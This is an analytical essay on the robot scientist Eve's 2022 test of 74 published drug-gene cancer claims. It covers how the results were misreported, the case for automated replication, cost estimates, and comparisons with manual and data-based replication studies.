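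Roper and colleagues also claim the "first statistically significant evidence" that 4OHT lowers AKT1 and that curcumin lowers PDK1, two effects that the original authors had reported as not significant. They do not describe searching the wider literature for earlier evidence. They also include both statements in the 22, which is a loose use of "confirmed". The original authors saw decreases that they could not distinguish from chance, so a significant decrease adds to their finding more than it repeats it.

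### What a failure to confirm means

A claim can fail Eve's test and still be true. The paper's sentence about the cases that failed reads, "this does prove that statements are not reproducible or robust", but the authors clearly meant "does not prove", because the next sentences list reasons why a sound result might fail. The University of Cambridge announcement states this correctly.

The reasons they list are differences in the cells, differences in the protocol, mistakes in their own experiments, and the assumption that protein and RNA levels move together. Too few readings could also make a real effect non-significant. With five readings, one in the wrong direction is enough. The number of readings for the 31 statements with no significant result is unpublished, so readers cannot distinguish a well-tested negative from a test that had little chance of finding anything. Errington and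 colleagues add that a finding that does not replicate may hold under narrower conditions than its authors assumed, or depend on conditions that nobody has identified.

The 13 opposite results are stronger evidence against the published claims than the 31 blanks, but most are not direct contradictions either. Only three came from a cell line used in the original paper: curcumin on CCND1, etoposide on p53, and resveratrol on PTEN. The etoposide paper was about particular versions of p53, which leaves two direct contradictions. For the other ten, the drug may act differently in different cells, though in one of these, SAHA on MTOR, the readers could not tell which cells the claim was about.

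Whether a finding counts as confirmed also depends on the criteria used. The commentary *What have we learned?* describes the several criteria by which the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology judged its replications, while Eve's labels depend on the direction of the effect and a single significance threshold.

### How the results reached the public

The University of Cambridge's announcement counted 22 of 74 papers as reproducible, but the 74 statements came from 64 papers, and the 21 confirmed statements came from 20. The distinction matters because one claim in a paper can be confirmed while another is contradicted. A single paper supplied three of the statements. Team 2 confirmed its claim that silibinin lowers MMP-2 but found the opposite of its claim that EGCG lowers uPA. The readers could not find the third claim, that silibinin lowers uPA, in the paper. The announcement also described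 repeatable results as "replicable under identical conditions", although 13 of the 43 repeatable changes went in the opposite direction to the published finding.

Other outlets repeated the error and added to it. WASP's *Robot Scientist 'Eve' Illuminates Reproducibility in Breast Cancer Research*, a news item from one of the funders, also counted papers rather than statements. Lab Manager's *Less than One Third of Cancer Research Results Are Reproducible* reprinted the announcement under a headline about cancer research as a whole. Mathas's *If Eve is Right* left out the 74, so only "22 papers" out of more than 12,000 seemed to have held up. All of these accounts described the papers as breast cancer research, but the cordycepin paper was about leukaemia, and the statement about resveratrol and ESR1 comes from a prostate cancer paper, *Resveratrol Reduces Prostate Cancer Growth and Metastasis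 by Inhibiting the Akt/MicroRNA-21 Pathway* (Sheth, Jajoo and colleagues, 2012). In 2026, King correctly described the 43 and the 22 as statements.

One blog post, ArnoldIT's *A Question about Robot Scientist Methods* (2022), went beyond repeating the announcement and mockingly asked whether anyone could replicate Eve's own results. It's a good question, because Roper and colleagues did not publish their data and code, including the counts behind the p-values, with the paper. They offer them on request.

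## King's case for automating replication

Roper and colleagues use their 74 tests to support a conclusion about how science should work. They argue that automation is "the only feasible way" to increase the share of published results that anyone has reproduced. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Retesting other people's results costs a lot and does little for a scientist's career, so people are unlikely ever to confirm more than a small fraction of the literature.
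2. Automation sidesteps these career disincentives.
3. Robots work longer and faster than people, pipette tiny volumes more accurately, and record each experiment in more detail, so automated tests are cheaper and more consistent.
4. If the share of retested results is to rise, robots will therefore have to do most of the work.

King restated the argument in 2026 with two changes. He now writes that people "will never" confirm more than a small fraction, where the 2022 paper had "unlikely". He also made his conclusion more careful by calling automation the only feasible way to raise the share "substantially". This is easier to defend, since a few more manual replications would also raise the share a little.

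A robot can keep better records, as King claims, but they only help if other scientists can see them. A robot can log exact times, temperatures, instrument settings and calibration data, as well as both the volume it was told to dispense and the volume it actually dispensed. Roper's team published no such logs and offers its data on request. Errington and colleagues write that "upon request" policies are known to be ineffective. When they asked the original authors for data on 193 cancer experiments, they got raw data for 31 and nothing for 131.

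### A probability for every claim

In 2026 King also described the system he would like to see. Software would extract claims and protocols from papers, translate them into a formal language, and rank the claims by importance, uncertainty and feasibility. Automated laboratories would then run repeated and independent experiments on the top-ranked claims. After each result, the system would update the probability that the claim is true. It would publish negative and inconclusive results along with positive ones.

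To update a probability, the system needs to know how often its test confirms true claims and how often it confirms false ones. Suppose that the claim "drug X lowers gene Y" starts at 50%, and that the test confirms 40% of true claims and 9% of false ones. (The 9% is half of the 18.5% false-positive rate calculated earlier, because only half of the errors would match the published direction.) Bayes' rule then gives

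P(true, if confirmed) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.82

P(true, if not confirmed) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.91) ≈ 0.40

With these numbers, we learn a lot from a confirmation but little from a failure. But the 40% is invented, and the 2022 study doesn't estimate the real figure. A laboratory could estimate it by testing well-established drug effects and counting how many it detects. Without that step, the system's probabilities would look much more exact than they are.

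The calculation also shows why repeats have to be independent. A second, independent confirmation would raise the probability from 82% to about 95%. If the second run repeats an error from the first, the probability should stay at 82%, and a system that treats the runs as independent will overestimate it.

### The $278 estimate

Roper and colleagues estimate that they could test the rest of their 35,925 statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 a statement. They expect most of the money to go to technical support and laboratory supplies, especially the compounds, but they give no breakdown and do not report what the pilot cost.

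The pilot tested 74 statements in about 18 months, or roughly one a week. The full plan requires about 138 a week, 145 times as fast. Roper and colleagues call this "straightforward up-scale engineering", which seems fair for the PCR itself. In the pilot's design, a statement needs about 48 wells per team: two cell lines, three repeat experiments, two genes (the target and the control) and four wells for each measurement. A 384-well plate therefore holds about eight statements, and one team would have to run about four plates per working day. The heating cycles for a plate take under an hour, plus the time to change temperature. Untreated samples would add some wells, but one or two machines could probably keep up.

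The shortage of suitable statements is a bigger problem. Only 9,393 of the 35,925 counted as gene-expression events, and only 2,172 involved a compound known to be on sale. A proper search might find more compounds, but in 2022 most of the statements in the estimate were not ready to test. Spending $10 million on 2,172 statements would come to about $4,600 each, although a study of that size would surely cost less in total. Each additional gene also needs its own probe, and in the pilot people added the probes by hand.

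Many of the statements would also be misreadings, and a robot test of a claim that nobody made has little value. Roper and colleagues say that their budget would cover human experts to check the statements before testing. This would be worth the money and looks affordable, since at ten minutes each, reading all 35,925 would take one person a little over three years of full-time work.

The paper compares its $278 with the $52,574 "per completed paper" that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent. Roper and colleagues acknowledge that the manual project repeated the main results of papers and that its cost includes correspondence with the original authors. Even so, the two figures use very different units. Errington and colleagues report a total of $1,524,640 for the replication experiments, which can be divided in several ways:

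| Unit in the manual project | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with an approved replication plan | 29 | $52,574 |
| Paper with at least one completed experiment | 23 | about $66,300 |
| Completed experiment | 50 | about $30,500 |
| Effect measured | 158 | about $9,650 |

The main text of the same paper gives the cost "per experiment" as about $53,000, which does not fit the total. Of these units, an effect, such as whether a treatment shrinks a tumour, is the closest to one of Eve's statements. Compared per effect, the robot would be about 35 times cheaper, not 189 times. Some of the remaining gap is because the manual project did harder work, including experiments on mice. But its total leaves out project staff and donated reagents, so its real cost was higher.

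Errington and colleagues budgeted $25,000 per paper for the manual project, but the final figure was more than double that. If Roper's 2022 estimate is too low by the same factor, testing a statement would cost about $585, and running every test at three separate sites could raise that to about $1,750, still less than a fifth of the manual cost per effect. For claims this simple, robots would probably be much cheaper than people even if the estimate is several times too low.

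The same figures support the premise that people can't do the job by hand. Testing one effect manually costs $9,650, so $10 million would pay for about 1,000 effects, a number equal to 3% of the 35,925 statements. Even generous funding for manual replication would leave most claims untested, so the premise doesn't depend only on career incentives.

### Manual replication and existing data

The Reproducibility Project measured 158 effects, about twice as many as the 74 statements that Eve tested, and it tested each more carefully. It chose experiments that supported the main conclusions of its 53 high-impact papers and paid independent laboratories to repeat them, using the original materials where possible. Reviewers approved the plans before the work began, and the project aimed for samples large enough to give at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Errington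 and colleagues could not design a complete protocol for any of the 193 planned experiments from the published paper alone. The whole process took an average of 197 weeks per paper.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, analyse 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments. For positive effects that the original papers reported numerically, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. Of the 97 such effects with significance tests, 42 (43%) were significant in the original direction, 48 were not significant, and 7 were significant in the opposite direction. If the original and replication experiments had been consistent with each other, about 87% should have been significant in the original direction.

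The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. For the positive effects, it was 79% if the replication only had to show an effect in the same direction as the original, and 18% if the original effect size had to fall within the replication's 95% confidence interval. When the team also included effects originally reported as null, 51 of 112 replications (46%) succeeded on most of five criteria.

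One of the project's results is evidence, though only weak evidence, against King's view that ambiguous protocols are a major source of irreproducibility. Errington and colleagues found no consistent association between replication success and whether the original authors had shared materials or given better clarifications of their methods. The evidence is weak because 83 of the 193 experiments had already dropped out after exchanges with the original authors, and those may have included the worst-documented ones.

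A third approach needs no new experiments. Danchev, Rzhetsky (also a co-author of the Eve paper) and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, took claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's expression from a curated database. They compared them with LINCS L1000, a collection of 1.3 million gene-expression profiles that robots had already produced by treating many cell lines with thousands of compounds. Both sources had data on 51,292 claims, more than the 35,925 statements Roper's team hoped to test. For each claim, they combined the L1000 results across cell lines, doses and treatment times, and checked whether the combined effect went in the published direction.

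The L1000 results matched 55.6% of the claims. Danchev and colleagues estimated the rate expected by chance at 50.3% by randomly reassigning the results among the claims. The match rate was 60.4% for the 21,181 claims where L1000 showed a consistent effect across conditions, and 52.2%, barely above chance, for the rest. Among the claims with consistent effects, the match rate exceeded chance by 45.5% for those with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, and by 19.0% for those with little support, mostly from a single paper.

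It is tempting to line up the three studies' success rates, but they measure different things:

| | Eve | Reproducibility Project | Danchev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was tested | 74 simple drug-gene statements | Main experiments from prominent papers | 51,292 drug-gene claims |
| Method | One standard protocol, two cell lines | Close repeats of the original experiments | Existing data from many cell lines and doses |
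| A success | A significant change in the published direction in any of up to four tests | A significant effect in the original direction | Same direction, significant or not |
| Success rate | 21 of 74 (28%) | 42 of 97 (43%) | 55.6% |
| Rate expected if the claims were worthless | About 9% | About 2.5% | About 50% |

The highest success rate in the table is the closest to what chance would produce. The claims also differ because the Reproducibility Project chose influential papers, Roper's team favoured well-known genes and cheap compounds, and Danchev's team used whatever appeared in both databases.

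The fairest available comparison is how often the direction matched. It matched in 22 of Eve's 35 clear cases, or 63%, which is close to Danchev's 60.4%. About 54% of Eve's would be expected to match by chance. But with only 35 cases, Eve's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 77%, so the comparison can't show which set of claims was more reliable.

Danchev's study supports King's general point, since it depended on data that robots produced. But it also casts doubt on the plan to scale up Eve's design. Eve's PCR test measures one chosen gene at a time, whereas an expression profile covers many genes and can be used to check many claims about the same drug. It would make sense to see how many statements existing profiles already cover before spending $10 million on testing them one by one.

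### Objections and replies

King concedes that a robot can be precise and still wrong, and adds that a software defect shared by several laboratories could make them all reproduce the same false result. He therefore asks for variation in equipment, implementation and location. The pilot's two teams differed very little in these respects.

Danchev and colleagues' results suggest that independence matters among human scientists too. Claims were less likely to match the L1000 data when the supporting papers came from a small group of overlapping authors using similar methods. For claims supported by many papers, the team estimates that the probability of a match was about 45% higher when the research community was decentralised. A single robotic facility that tested the whole literature would be about as centralised as possible.

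In *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist*, Amaral makes a related point about a study by Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans. The commentary is not about Eve, although its title and date (May 2022, a month after the Eve paper) could suggest that it is. Neither it nor the study is evidence about whether Eve's tests were sound. Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans extracted claims about gene interactions from papers and compared them with LINCS data from 77 cell lines. They too found that claims were less robust when the investigators and institutions behind them were less independent. Amaral thinks the main lesson may be about how science is organised, and suggests capping the funding that any one researcher controls.

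**The simple claims that robots test are not a paper's main finding.** A cancer paper might argue that a drug slows tumours by blocking a particular pathway, and mention that the drug lowers the expression of one gene. Confirming the gene result leaves most of the argument untested. Roper and colleagues accept that papers contain "much more sophisticated and nuanced results" than their method can handle. The best reply is that small claims are useful in large numbers, for instance as parts of the kind of large causal model DARPA wanted. The team also sees robot tests as a first filter. Other automated laboratories would repeat the confirmed results, and researchers would then test them in patients' tissue and eventually in patients.

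A filter can also discard good leads. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas for clinical trials. They read the Reproducibility Project as evidence that the machine currently passes many irreproducible findings, but say that its performance needs more study. A robot filter's performance needs study too, because if Eve misses most real effects, dropping every claim it fails to confirm could do more harm than good.

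**Most results may not be worth retesting.** King assumes that a much larger share of results should be retested. Errington and colleagues doubt this because only a small part of the literature has much influence on later research. They would concentrate replication on that part, where even a modest amount of money could prevent a lot of wasted work. In his 2026 proposal, King moves in this direction by ranking claims before testing them.

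According to IFP, a US think tank, whether a replication is a good investment depends on the chance that it overturns the finding, the attention the finding would otherwise attract, the share of that attention a failed replication would prevent, and the cost of the replication. If a test has a 50% chance of overturning a claim, and doing so would prevent 20% of the follow-up spending, the test saves 10% of that spending on average. A $9,650 manual test then pays for itself if the follow-up work would cost more than $96,500, while a $278 robot test pays for itself if that work would cost more than $2,780. Cheap tests make many more claims worth checking, though not all. The robot's advantage would shrink if scientists gave less weight to its failed replications than to manual ones, as they reasonably might after a single test at one dose.

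Although robots have no careers to protect, the people who run them face the same trouble with grants, journals and annoyed authors as anyone else who replicates published work. Roper and colleagues suggest informing the original authors automatically, but this may not make them less annoyed. Automation does reduce the number of people who have to act against their own interests. A single funder and a few laboratories could test thousands of claims, while manual replication on that scale would need a large part of the profession to take part. This is an advantage, but it makes the plan depend on the decision of one or two funders.

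### What is still missing

In 2022, Roper and colleagues wrote that full automation would need laboratories flexible enough to do what a typical cell biologist does, software that can extract nearly all the experimental details from a paper, and an AI system that understands enough cell biology to interpret the literature and design its own tests. They considered the AI system the hardest of the three.

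Progress has been clearest in reading protocols, at least in chemistry. In 2026, a system called Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents translated procedures from published papers into XDL, a programming language for chemical synthesis. It found the steps that the equipment could not perform, revised the code, and sent the result to be run and checked in the laboratory. Cell biology is probably harder, because the cells themselves vary and papers often leave out how the authors handled them. King warns that letting a language model turn prose directly into robot commands is unsafe unless other software checks the commands against the equipment, the stock of materials, the units and the safety rules.

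Laboratories are becoming easier to connect. A 2025 system, IvoryOS, ran six different automated laboratories through the same web interface, and King's demand for varied equipment requires this sort of tool. Choosing experiments better could also reduce costs. BATCHIE, a method for planning tests of drug combinations, made useful predictions for 206 drugs and 16 cell lines after about 4% of the possible experiments. A similar method might remove the need to test every statement on a list of 35,925. But King writes that all existing AI scientists still choose from a small set of actions defined by people, so the hardest of the three parts remains unsolved.

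AI agents could check for a different kind of error by rerunning published analyses, which doesn't require a laboratory. They would need the original data and code, which cancer papers have rarely supplied. The Reproducibility Project found a reported statistical analysis for 78 experiments, and only one of those had any analysis code openly available. Rerunning an analysis also can't show whether a drug would have the same effect on a fresh batch of cells.

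King argued in 2026 that automated testing of biological claims is already feasible, and his example was still the 2022 test of 74 statements. No larger run of that design seems to have been published.
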